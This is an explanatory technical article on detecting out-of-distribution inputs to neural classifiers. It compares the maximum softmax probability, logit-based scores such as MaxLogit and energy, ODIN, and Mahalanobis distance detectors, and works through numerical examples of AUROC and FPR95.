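# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with one score or with the full softmax profile

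## The detection task and the measures of success

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs outside what a machine-learning model learned to handle. In the usual setting, a neural network sorts images, texts or recordings into a fixed list of classes, and an attached detector decides whether a new input belongs to any of them. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. Without a detector, the classifier labels every selfie as some dish. Open-set recognition, an older line of work, deals with nearly the same problem, and Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat the two as essentially one task for classifiers with several classes.

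### From an image to a predicted class

Take a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and truck, and give it a photograph of a cat. The network's layers turn the pixels into a vector of activations. The activations in the last layer before the output layer are the *features*, often several hundred to a few thousand numbers. The output layer multiplies the features by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class, which yields one unnormalised score per class. These scores are the *logits*. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁ to zₖ of a classifier with k classes into probabilities:

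pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

Suppose the cat photograph produces the logits (4, 2, 0). Their exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 62.99. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives about (0.87, 0.12, 0.02), which is the *softmax vector*, or softmax profile. The predicted class is the one with the largest entry, here cat.

The softmax vector has no entry for "none of these". Its entries always sum to one, so with three classes the largest is always at least a third. The vector also depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of (−6, −8, −10) give the same vector as (4, 2, 0), so an image that produces a weak response for every class can still get a probability of 87% for the first class.

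Bendale and Boult (2015) point out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that adding an "other" class to the training data helps only with the kinds of "other" that the developers thought to collect. One of their examples is a picture of rocks that a standard image network labelled as a baseball. Some strange inputs produce flat softmax vectors, but others produce a high top probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the top probability averaged 91%.

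*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained only to tell trucks from cars. Because training rewards whatever features separate those two classes, the network can label a dog a truck with high confidence if the dog happens to share some of the truck features, however obvious the difference is to a person.

### What counts as out of distribution

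An *in-distribution* (ID) input is similar to the classifier's training data and belongs to one of its classes. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from another source and usually belongs to none of those classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) uses a strict definition for images, under which an image is OOD only if it contains no object from any trained class, even in the background.

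The literature calls a change in an input's appearance *covariate shift* and a new class *semantic shift*, and most work on detection aims to reject only the second. A model should still classify a blurry dog as a dog, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) put it in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark. Yang and colleagues accept, however, that in high-risk work such as medical imaging it can be right to reject anything that departs from the training data, even if its class is known. Whoever builds a detector has to decide which shifts it should reject before measuring its performance. If a car's vision model learned from daytime images, for example, the specification determines whether rejecting every night scene is correct or an error.

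OOD inputs that closely resemble the training classes are called *near-OOD*, and those that do not are called *far-OOD*. *COOkeD* (2025) distinguishes the two by type of shift, where near-OOD images show new classes in a familiar visual style and far-OOD images show new classes in a different style.

Three image collections recur in the experiments. Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes CIFAR-10 as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 of the images for training. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 as near-OOD, because both datasets show everyday objects, and handwritten digits or surface textures as far-OOD. They found no clear way to judge resemblance by meaning with ImageNet's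 1,000 classes, so they sorted the OOD sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. On ImageNet, "near" therefore partly means "hard for existing detectors" and cannot explain why a detector fails there.

The response to a rejected input depends on the system. A photo service can withhold its answer, while a self-driving car may hand control to the driver. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, add the option of a safe fallback mode with reduced performance, and note that detections can also trigger retraining. The right choice often depends on the kind of OOD input, such as a corrupted image or a new class worth learning, and a single score rarely identifies the kind. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared the scores that several detectors gave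 to different kinds of OOD input, with CIFAR-10 as the training data. The scores separated OOD from ID inputs well, but the scores for different kinds of OOD input overlapped heavily.

### The scoring rule and four kinds of score

Nearly all detectors compute a score S(x) for the input x and accept the input if S(x) is at least some threshold τ; otherwise they reject it. Here a higher score means a more familiar input, so a distance, which is larger for less familiar inputs, is negated. Many detectors are *post-hoc*, meaning they use an already trained classifier without changing its weights. As *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes, this generally avoids a trade-off with accuracy on in-distribution inputs.

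Every detector gives a yes-or-no answer, so at some point it reduces its evidence to one number. Detectors differ in how early they do this and what rule they use.

The earliest way to reduce the softmax vector to one score is to keep only its largest entry, the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), which is 0.87 for the cat photograph. MSP remains the standard baseline. A *feature distance* does not use the softmax vector. It measures how far the input's features lie from those of the training data, commonly as the *Mahalanobis distance*, which is the distance from a class mean in units of the features' spread in each direction.

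The other two kinds of score use more of the softmax vector. A *shape score* uses all or many of its entries but ignores which class each belongs to. The familiar example is entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln 3, about 1.10, when three classes share it equally. The cat photograph scores 0.44. A *class profile*, or template, is the average softmax vector of the ID inputs that the classifier assigns to one class. A profile-based detector compares the new vector with the profiles, entry by entry, and scores their similarity. KL-Matching, one of the methods that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, scores an input by its smallest divergence from any profile.

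Swapping the last two entries of the cat photograph's vector gives 0.87 cat, 0.02 dog and 0.12 truck, and leaves the top probability and the entropy unchanged. If dog is normally the runner-up for cats, only the comparison with the cat profile shows that the new vector is unusual.

Whether the extra information pays is a separate matter. Hendrycks and Gimpel already tried a shape score in 2016, the divergence of the softmax vector from a uniform one, and its results closely tracked those of the top probability. (Some detectors also score the logits directly, before the softmax, for instance by taking the largest logit.)

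### AUROC and FPR95

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that accepts every input is 99% accurate but catches no OOD inputs. Researchers mainly use two other measures.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold varies, so AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold. *FPR95* is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower values are better.

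Here are two invented detectors, each scoring 20 ID inputs and 5 OOD inputs.

| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of the ID scores | 0.82 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 | the same |
| Other two ID scores | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| OOD scores | 0.95, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.75, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Threshold that accepts 19 of 20 ID inputs | 0.80 | 0.55 |
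| FPR95 | 20% | 60% |

There are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs of one ID and one OOD input. A pair counts as one point if the OOD input scores lower, and a tie counts as half a point. For the first detector, the OOD input at 0.95 scores below four ID inputs and ties with one, which gives 4.5 points. The OOD input at 0.70 scores below 19 ID inputs, the one at 0.60 scores below 19 and ties with one, and the last two score below all 20. The total is 4.5 + 19 + 19.5 + 20 + 20 = 83, so the AUROC is 0.83. With the threshold set at 0.80 to accept 19 of the 20 ID inputs, the detector also accepts one of the five OOD inputs.

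The same count for the second detector gives 18 + 18 + 18 + 19 + 20 = 93, so its AUROC is clearly better. But to accept 19 ID inputs, it has to lower its threshold to 0.55, which also admits three of the five OOD inputs. AUROC averages over all pairs, so one badly placed OOD input greatly lowers the first detector's AUROC. FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring ID inputs, and the second detector gives low scores to two ID inputs when only one can be rejected.

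Which detector is better depends on how many ID inputs the system can reject. If it can reject two in twenty, the second detector can use a threshold of 0.80 and let no OOD input through, while the first still lets through the OOD input it scores at 0.95.

Real detectors can also have a fairly high AUROC while accepting many OOD inputs. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN, a refinement of the top-probability score, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. With small ImageNet pictures as the OOD inputs, AUROC was 99.1% and ODIN accepted 4.3% of them at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. With photographs of house numbers, AUROC was 89.9% and ODIN accepted 50.9% at the same threshold.

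Papers define FPR95 in two ways, so anyone comparing published figures also has to check which definition each paper uses. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), the paper behind ODIN, uses the definition given here, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class instead. So does *MorphSNN* (2026), where FPR95 is the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Switching definitions leaves AUROC unchanged but can reverse a ranking by FPR95. In the table above, catching 95% of five OOD inputs means catching all five. To do that, the first detector must reject every input scoring up to 0.95, including 16 of its 20 ID inputs, or 80%. The second must reject every input scoring up to 0.75, including two ID inputs,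 or 10%.

The two measures can also diverge under the reversed definition. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark that uses this definition, found poor error rates for Mahalanobis distance even where its AUROC was still useful.

Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. If every ID input scored 0.51 and every OOD input 0.50, AUROC and FPR95 would be perfect (1 and 0), yet a small error in setting the threshold could cause the detector to reject every input or none. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore recommend plotting both kinds of error against the threshold, and using one threshold for all OOD test sets, chosen without looking at them. FPR95 as defined here meets the second recommendation if the threshold comes from ID data alone. Neither measure accounts for how common OOD inputs are in use, which affects how many rejections are false alarms. Both also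 depend on the quality of the test images, and some OOD test images contain ID objects.

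## Scoring an input by its highest softmax probability

The MSP detector scores an input by its largest softmax probability, which the classifier already computes, and rejects the input if the score falls below a threshold. The threshold comes from ID inputs held back from training, and could be, for example, the score that 95% of them reach. The cat photograph with logits (4, 2, 0) scores 0.87, so it passes at a threshold of 0.80 and fails at 0.90.

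The method needs no OOD examples, no stored training data and no second pass through the network. Anyone with a working classifier can try it in a few lines of code, and a more elaborate detector justifies the extra work only if it performs better.

### The 2016 study

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the same score on two tasks. In the first, they checked whether MSP separates a classifier's correct answers from its mistakes on ordinary test data. In the second, they mixed the test data with inputs from other datasets, or with noise, and checked whether MSP separates the two sources. They used small image classifiers, text classifiers and a speech recogniser. Some of their results:

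| Classifier trained on | What MSP had to detect | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | its own errors | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | its own errors | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | its own errors | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of scenes | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of scenes | 91% |
| Handwritten digits | letters in printed typefaces | 85% |
| 15 newsgroup subjects | posts on 5 other subjects | 75% |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | words from weblogs | 61% |

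The weblog result is close to chance. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to weblogs being more like newspaper text than tweets are. The same tagger reached 80% on tweets.

They also warned against reading the score as the probability that a prediction is correct. When the classifiers were wrong, their top probability still averaged 80% for CIFAR-10 and 86% for digits. The CIFAR-100 classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 77%, but real photographs of scenes only 56%. Detection can still work because it depends only on how inputs rank by score. Noise averaged 91% on the digit classifier, yet the AUROC was 90% because most real digits scored higher.

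Maximum softmax probability (MSP) responds to inputs that confuse the classifier, so it can miss unfamiliar inputs that don't, and no choice of threshold removes this limit. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's speech experiments, background noise raised a network's error rate only from 29.69% to 30.43%. MSP averaged an AUROC of just 80% on the unfamiliar recordings, while an extra module trained on the network's internal activations and on artificially noised examples reached 97%.

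### Why MSP works at all

Ordinary training does not reward a network for low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, so it is surprising that MSP detects them. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) report that softmax confidence reaches an AUROC of 75% to 99% on common image benchmarks, and that methods designed to capture a network's uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. They found two causes for MSP's success, both in how deep networks arrange and extract features.

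The first is the layout of the decision boundaries. Leaving aside the added constant, the logit for class i is the product of that class's weight vector wᵢ and the feature vector z:

zᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖z‖ cos θᵢ

Here ‖z‖ is the length of the feature vector, and θᵢ is the angle between it and the class's weight vector. In trained networks, Pearce and colleagues found that the weight vectors had similar lengths and were spread roughly evenly in direction, with each class's features clustered along its own vector. Confidence is high inside these clusters and low near the boundaries between them. The usual threshold rejects an OOD input only if it falls closer to a boundary than 95% of the training data, and the even spread of the weight vectors makes that region large.

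They tested this by freezing the output weights in different layouts and training the rest of the network on three classes of handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as the OOD inputs. The network classified digits with over 99% accuracy under every layout. AUROC was 98.9% with the evenly spread layout, about the same as with ordinary trainable weights, but between 69.5% and 73.6% with three uneven layouts. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to whether MSP will work on a given classifier.

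The other cause is that a deep network's layers learn to respond to whatever distinguishes the training classes and filter out most other information. An unfamiliar image usually contains few of these features, or contains them in odd combinations, so its feature vector tends to be short and poorly aligned with every class. In one example from Pearce and colleagues, digits produced feature vectors with lengths of about 8 to 10, and clothing produced vectors with lengths of about 1 to 4.

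Shorter feature vectors produce flatter softmax vectors. If the cat photograph's feature vector keeps its direction but halves in length, the logits fall from (4, 2, 0) to (2, 1, 0), and MSP drops from 0.87 to 0.67. Halving the length again lowers MSP to 0.51.

To test the filter more severely, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, then fed it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns that received the highest confidence all contained shapes resembling digits.

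They also estimated where the detection errors come from. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on each of five datasets and used the other four as OOD inputs. Entropy, the shape score they used for this estimate, averaged an AUROC of 88.4%, and MSP averaged 87.7%. Entropy fell 11.6 points short of a perfect AUROC, and they attributed 7.4 of those points to *feature overlap*, where an OOD input and an ID input land in the same place in feature space. No score computed from the features or the logits can separate such inputs. They attributed the other 4.2 points to the combined effect of overconfidence outside the training clusters and genuine overlap between classes. This split is rough because it depends on how well their model of the feature density fits.

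### High confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that networks built from ReLU units and the usual convolution and pooling layers make more confident predictions as an input moves away from the training data. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

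Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. As a number α grows, the scaled input αx eventually stays in one region. From then on, the logits and the gaps between them change linearly with α. Since softmax depends on those gaps, the top probability approaches 1. The proof assumes only that no two classes have the same linear function in that region, which is true of practically any trained network.

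For example, suppose that in the outermost region the logits are α × (0.4, 0.2, 0). At α = 10 they are (4, 2, 0) and MSP is 0.87. At α = 20 they are (8, 4, 0) and MSP is 0.98, and at α = 50 it exceeds 0.9999. Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't prevent this, because MSP then reaches the same values at a proportionally larger α.

The theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values have a fixed range. Pearce and colleagues add that a digit with magnified pixel intensities is arguably still a digit. The risk is more direct for inputs without natural limits, such as some sensor readings. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, show that layer normalisation prevents the problem because it rescales each input's activations separately,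 which keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalisation does not prevent it, because it rescales by statistics of the training data. Their remedy is an extra "none of these" class whose logit grows with the square of the features, so that it eventually exceeds every other class's logit. This requires further training with a set of OOD examples.

Images can still get very high confidence for other reasons. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical imaging, includes a classifier of surgical instruments. When the classifier predicted "grasper", its softmax probability averaged 79.07% for ID images and 94.04% for images from another surgical dataset. The OOD images clustered near the grasper class in feature space, a case of feature overlap. Detectors based on the classifier's output averaged an AUROC of 33.71% on that dataset. An AUROC below 50% means that the score usually ranks OOD images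 as more familiar than ID images, so a threshold on it would reject ID images first.

### Low confidence on familiar inputs

MSP can also be misleadingly low for a familiar input. Suppose the three classes are husky, malamute and truck, and a clear photograph of a sled dog produces the logits (4, 4, 0). Each breed's logit is as high as the cat's in the earlier example, where the logits were (4, 2, 0). But the two breeds split the probability, so MSP falls from 0.87 to about 0.50. A detector with a threshold of 0.80 would reject the dog as unfamiliar, although only its breed is uncertain.

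In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) identified similarity between classes as a reason that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) does poorly with many classes. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are fairly distinct, but many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes look alike. A photograph may resemble several of them, so the classifier can split its probability among them and give even an in-distribution photograph a low MSP.

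Their remedy, *MaxLogit*, is to skip the softmax and use the largest logit itself as the score:

MaxLogit(x) = max(z₁, …, zₖ)

It is 4 for both the cat and the sled dog. The *energy score* of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses all the logits:

energy score(x) = ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

The energy is the negative of this quantity, and Liu and colleagues flip the sign so that familiar inputs score higher. The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy score is usually close to MaxLogit, but each additional class with a high logit raises it. The cat scores ln 62.99, or 4.14, and the sled dog scores ln 110.20, or 4.70.

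*Temperature scaling* divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities without changing which class ranks first. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommends it as a simple way to correct overconfidence on ID inputs, with the aim that, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Rashid and colleagues point out that this calibration does not correct overconfidence on OOD inputs.

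The table applies these scores to the cat, the sled dog and the weak response from the previous section, with logits (−6, −8, −10).

| Score | Cat (4, 2, 0) | Sled dog (4, 4, 0) | Weak response (−6, −8, −10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| MSP with T = 2 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| MSP with T = 1000 | 0.3340 | 0.3338 | 0.3340 |
| MaxLogit | 4 | 4 | −6 |
| Energy score | 4.14 | 4.70 | −5.86 |

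MaxLogit and the energy score both score the two photographs far above the weak response. MSP ranks the sled dog last at every temperature, below even the weak response. But the logit scores do not prevent overconfidence far from the data. When the logits grow from (4, 2, 0) to (20, 10, 0), MaxLogit rises from 4 to 20, and the energy score also rises.

### What the energy score recovers

The three scores are related by a simple identity:

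ln MSP = MaxLogit − energy score

For the cat, this gives 4 − 4.14 = −0.14, and exp(−0.14) is 0.87. Liu and colleagues use the identity to explain MSP's weakness. Both terms on the right tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the useful signal. In their example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave an ID image a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99. The energy scores were further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11.

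They then compared the scores on six OOD datasets using a Wide ResNet, another common image network. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. AUROC fell on two of the six datasets, textures and house numbers. With CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 dropped from 80.4% to 73.6% and the average AUROC rose from 75.5% to 79.6%.

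Liu and colleagues also argue that the energy score has a theoretical advantage because it tracks how probable an input is under the training distribution. This claim needs some caution because the standard training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. The loss therefore does not directly fix the overall level of the logits, which is what the energy score adds to MSP. The filtering effect explains the gains more concretely, since weak features lead to small logits. But trained networks only tend to behave this way, so a builder has to check that the effect holds for their classifier.

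### ODIN and very high temperatures

ODIN combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input. It computes the top probability at temperature T, then shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises this probability. The top probability for the altered image is the score. The shift tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images, which widens the gap between them. ODIN requires a gradient computation and a second pass through the network for each input.

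In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, ODIN improved on MSP most with CIFAR-100. On a DenseNet, FPR95 for cropped ImageNet pictures fell from 67.8% with MSP to 17.3% with ODIN. When the OOD images were random noise, MSP accepted 95.4% of them and ODIN accepted 0.2%. The improvement also depended on the network. With CIFAR-10 and cropped ImageNet pictures, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on the DenseNet, but only from 38.9% to 23.4% on a Wide ResNet.

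These figures somewhat overstate ODIN's performance, because the experimenters chose T and ε for each OOD dataset using 1,000 images from that dataset. They report that the choice of tuning images seems unimportant, but Hendrycks and colleagues left ODIN out of their main comparison because it needs such images.

The temperatures they tried went up to 1,000, far higher than calibration would suggest. At such values every zᵢ/T is close to zero, where exp(zᵢ/T) is about 1 + zᵢ/T. With k classes and an average logit of z̄, the top probability is then approximately

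(1/k) × (1 + (MaxLogit − z̄)/T)

So at a very high temperature, the score ranks inputs by how far the top logit exceeds the average logit. This helps little with the sled dog when there are three classes, because the second breed raises the average a great deal, but it helps much more with 1,000 classes. Suppose one logit is 10 and the other 999 are 0. MSP at the normal temperature is 0.96, and it drops to 0.49 if a second logit also rises to 10. The top logit's lead over the average only falls from 9.99 to 9.98. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), later studies attributed ODIN's success to this return from probabilities to logits, and that finding led to MaxLogit.

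High temperatures have the opposite effect on the energy score, which approaches a constant plus the average of all the logits, so the top class hardly counts. Liu and colleagues found that detection got worse as the temperature T rose, and they recommend leaving it at 1. With only two classes, temperature doesn't change how MSP ranks inputs, because the score depends only on the gap between the two logits.

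### MSP and MaxLogit with few and many classes

Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether similar classes cause problems in practice by training one ResNet-50 on ImageNet and another on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The OOD inputs included two types of noise, textures, computer-generated blobs and photographs of other scenes. For CIFAR-10, they reused an earlier experimental setup.

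| Training data | Classes | Mean AUROC, MSP | Mean AUROC, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.08% | 90.22% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 85.2% | 87.2% |
| Places365 | 365 | 76.0% | 85.8% |

(The MSP results they list for the six OOD sets on ImageNet average 83.8%, not 85.2%, so the gain there may be closer to 3.5 points.)

The average gain combines very different results across OOD sets. For a classifier trained on Places365, MaxLogit raised AUROC on the synthetic blobs from 72% to 98%, which accounts for about half of the average gain. On textures, AUROC rose from 65% to 79%. On photographs of 69 kinds of scene outside the training classes, the most realistic of the five tests, it rose only from 61% to 64%. MaxLogit is the better default for a classifier with hundreds of classes, but it barely improves detection of near-OOD inputs.

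Besides the number of classes, the networks, image sizes and OOD sets also differ between CIFAR-10 and the larger datasets, so the pattern fits the explanation based on similar classes but doesn't prove it. A second experiment supports that explanation more directly. Hendrycks and colleagues scored individual pixels in driving scenes to find strange objects on or near the road. MSP raised many false alarms along the edges between ordinary objects, and MaxLogit raised fewer. At an edge between road and pavement, both classes can have high logits, just as the two breeds did for the sled dog. Switching from MSP to MaxLogit raised AUROC from 87.7% to 89.3% on simulated scenes and from 87.7% to 92.6% on real ones.

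MaxLogit also works for classifiers that assign several labels to one image and so have no softmax. Adding a softmax to such a classifier in order to use MSP lowered AUROC by 19.6% on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes.

Recent work supports the view that the choice of score matters less when there are few classes. Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and tested them on images of house numbers. MSP reached a mean AUROC of 88.16% and entropy 88.40%. MSP's standard deviation across training runs was 3.19 points, over ten times the difference between the two scores, so one detector's apparent advantage on a single trained network can be due to chance variation in training. MSP's mean AUROC rose to 94.33% when they replaced the standard training loss with their own. By contrast, *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using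 Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) reports that MaxLogit repeatedly performed better, because the softmax can discard useful structure in the logits.

### Catching the classifier's own errors

MSP works best on the first of the two tasks from 2016, now usually called *failure prediction*. With logits of (4, 4, 0) for the sled dog, the classifier is close to guessing between husky and malamute, so its answer may well be wrong. MSP's low score is therefore the right warning about whether to trust the label, even though it is a false alarm about whether the image is familiar. MaxLogit gives the sled dog the same score as the much clearer cat, and the energy score ranks the sled dog above the cat.

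In two benchmarks from 2022, MSP was hard to beat at this task. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared methods from several research fields and found none that outperformed a softmax baseline across a range of realistic causes of failure. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found no advanced score that was consistently better than MSP across its datasets.

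MSP's role had changed little by October 2026. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) still treat it as the standard failure predictor and report that detectors based on feature distance consistently do worse than MSP at finding errors. Their method combines MSP with the distance from an input's features to those of correctly classified training images of the predicted class, measured after removing the main directions in which the features vary. The combined score matched or improved on MSP's AUROC in 379 of 385 combinations of network and test condition.

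The gains shrink as MSP gets better. Shin and Kim compared two versions of one network that differed only in how well MSP ranked their errors. The combination raised AUROC by 0.42 percentage points in the version where MSP ranked errors less well, and by 0.08 in the other. The largest gains came on unusual natural images, such as artistic renditions of familiar objects and objects in odd positions.

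A system that must catch both errors and OOD inputs can use a separate score for each. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose accepting an answer only if its OOD score and its MSP each pass a separate threshold. In their tests, adding an OOD score to MSP clearly helped with far-OOD inputs but made little difference with near-OOD ones.

Rounding can make MSP less effective for any task. In the commonly used 32-bit floating-point format, the highest probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds the others by about 18. Inputs with very confident predictions then all score 1, so no threshold can separate them. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* recommends converting the logits to 64-bit numbers, or applying temperature scaling, before the softmax.

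## Scoring an input by its distance from the training data

Distance-based detectors can reject an unfamiliar input even when its top softmax probability is high, if its features are unusual. Besides the classifier, they need either the stored training features or statistics computed from them.

### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee and colleagues proposed the standard version in 2018. It has four steps, which Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, set out as follows.

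1. Run the training inputs through the network and average the features of each class, which gives a mean μ_c for every class c.
2. Subtract from each training feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all the differences together. It describes how widely features spread around their class means in each direction.
3. For a new input with features z, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean: d_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).
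4. Negate the smallest of these distances to get the score: S(x) = −min d_c(z).

The first two steps happen once, before deployment. The original detector also used features from lower layers, but most later work uses only the last layer before the output.

For example, a classifier might have two features and two classes, with class A's mean at (0, 0) and class B's at (6, 0). The covariance is diag(4, 0.25), so the horizontal feature has a variance of 4, the vertical feature has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The squared distance from an input to a class mean is then the squared horizontal difference divided by 4, plus the squared vertical difference divided by 0.25.

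The point (0, 1.5) is at a squared distance of 1.5²/0.25 = 9 from A and 18 from B. The point (3, 0) is at a squared distance of 3²/4 = 2.25 from both. In ordinary distance, (3, 0) is twice as far from A as (0, 1.5) is, but it is 1.5 standard deviations away, while (0, 1.5) is 3 standard deviations away. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, about 95% of them lie within a squared distance of 6 from the class mean. A detector with a threshold of 6 accepts (3, 0) and rejects (0, 1.5).

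Dividing by the variance gives the most weight to directions in which the training features hardly vary. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) recomputed the distances for several pretrained image networks using only some of the directions. Some networks came close to their best FPR95 with a few high-variance directions, while others needed nearly all directions. One vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) did best with mostly low-variance directions.

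### Estimating the covariance

Low-variance directions are also the hardest to estimate, which is one reason to pool the classes. A separate covariance for each class would let classes have different shapes. But ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so each matrix would have about 2.1 million distinct entries, and ImageNet has only about 1,200 training images per class. With fewer images than features, a class's images don't vary at all in some directions, and computing the distance would require dividing by zero. Pooling all the classes gives about 1.2 million difference vectors to estimate one matrix.

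Even a pooled matrix can contain variances close to zero, so implementations often add a small constant to every variance. *COMBOOD* (2026) points out that a large constant makes the Mahalanobis distance nearly proportional to ordinary distance. In the example, adding 1 changes the variances to 5 and 1.25, which gives both (0, 1.5) and (3, 0) a squared distance of 1.8 from A. Adding 4 instead reverses their original order, with squared distances of 0.53 for (0, 1.5) and 1.13 for (3, 0).

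Outlying training features can cause similar errors, according to *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025). They inflate the variance in their direction, so OOD inputs in that direction appear closer. Suppose one training feature vector in a hundred lies 10 units above or below its class mean, perhaps because of mislabelled images. The vertical variance rises from 0.25 to about 1.25, and the squared distance of (0, 1.5) falls from 9 to 1.8, so the detector now accepts it.

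### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

The Mahalanobis detector assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share one covariance. Müller and Hein found that some strong networks violate both assumptions. Their main example is SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet. They tested it on NINCO, a set of OOD images that Bitterwolf and colleagues collected for ImageNet classifiers, and its FPR95 was 58.2%. Another transformer, ViT-B, was less accurate (84.5%) but had a much better FPR95 of 31.3%.

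The difference came from the lengths of the feature vectors. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all vectors have about the same length. SwinV2-B's vectors varied far more than that, both between and within classes, and the score depended largely on length. Inputs with short feature vectors scored as close to the training data and inputs with long ones as far from it, whether they were ID or OOD. When Müller and Hein shortened the vectors of OOD inputs, detection got worse, and when they lengthened them, it improved.

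A class with short feature vectors has its mean near the origin, so a short vector from any source lies fairly close to that mean. This helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors often accept plain black or single-colour images, whose weak activations produce short vectors. MSP tends to make the opposite error, rejecting in-distribution inputs with short vectors, because short vectors flatten the softmax.

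*Mahalanobis++* divides every feature vector by its length before the four steps, so only its direction counts. This also made the class variances more alike for SwinV2-B, where Müller and Hein's measure of how far they depart from the pooled variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The measure stayed at 0.05 for the ViT-B, which already fitted the assumptions. Müller and Hein report consistent improvements in detection across 44 ImageNet models.

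The gain from scaling to unit length depends on the network. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) tested ImageNet classifiers on five OOD sets with and without this scaling. It raised ResNet-50's mean AUROC from 66.5% to 87.1%, but ViT-B's only from 87.1% to 87.9%.

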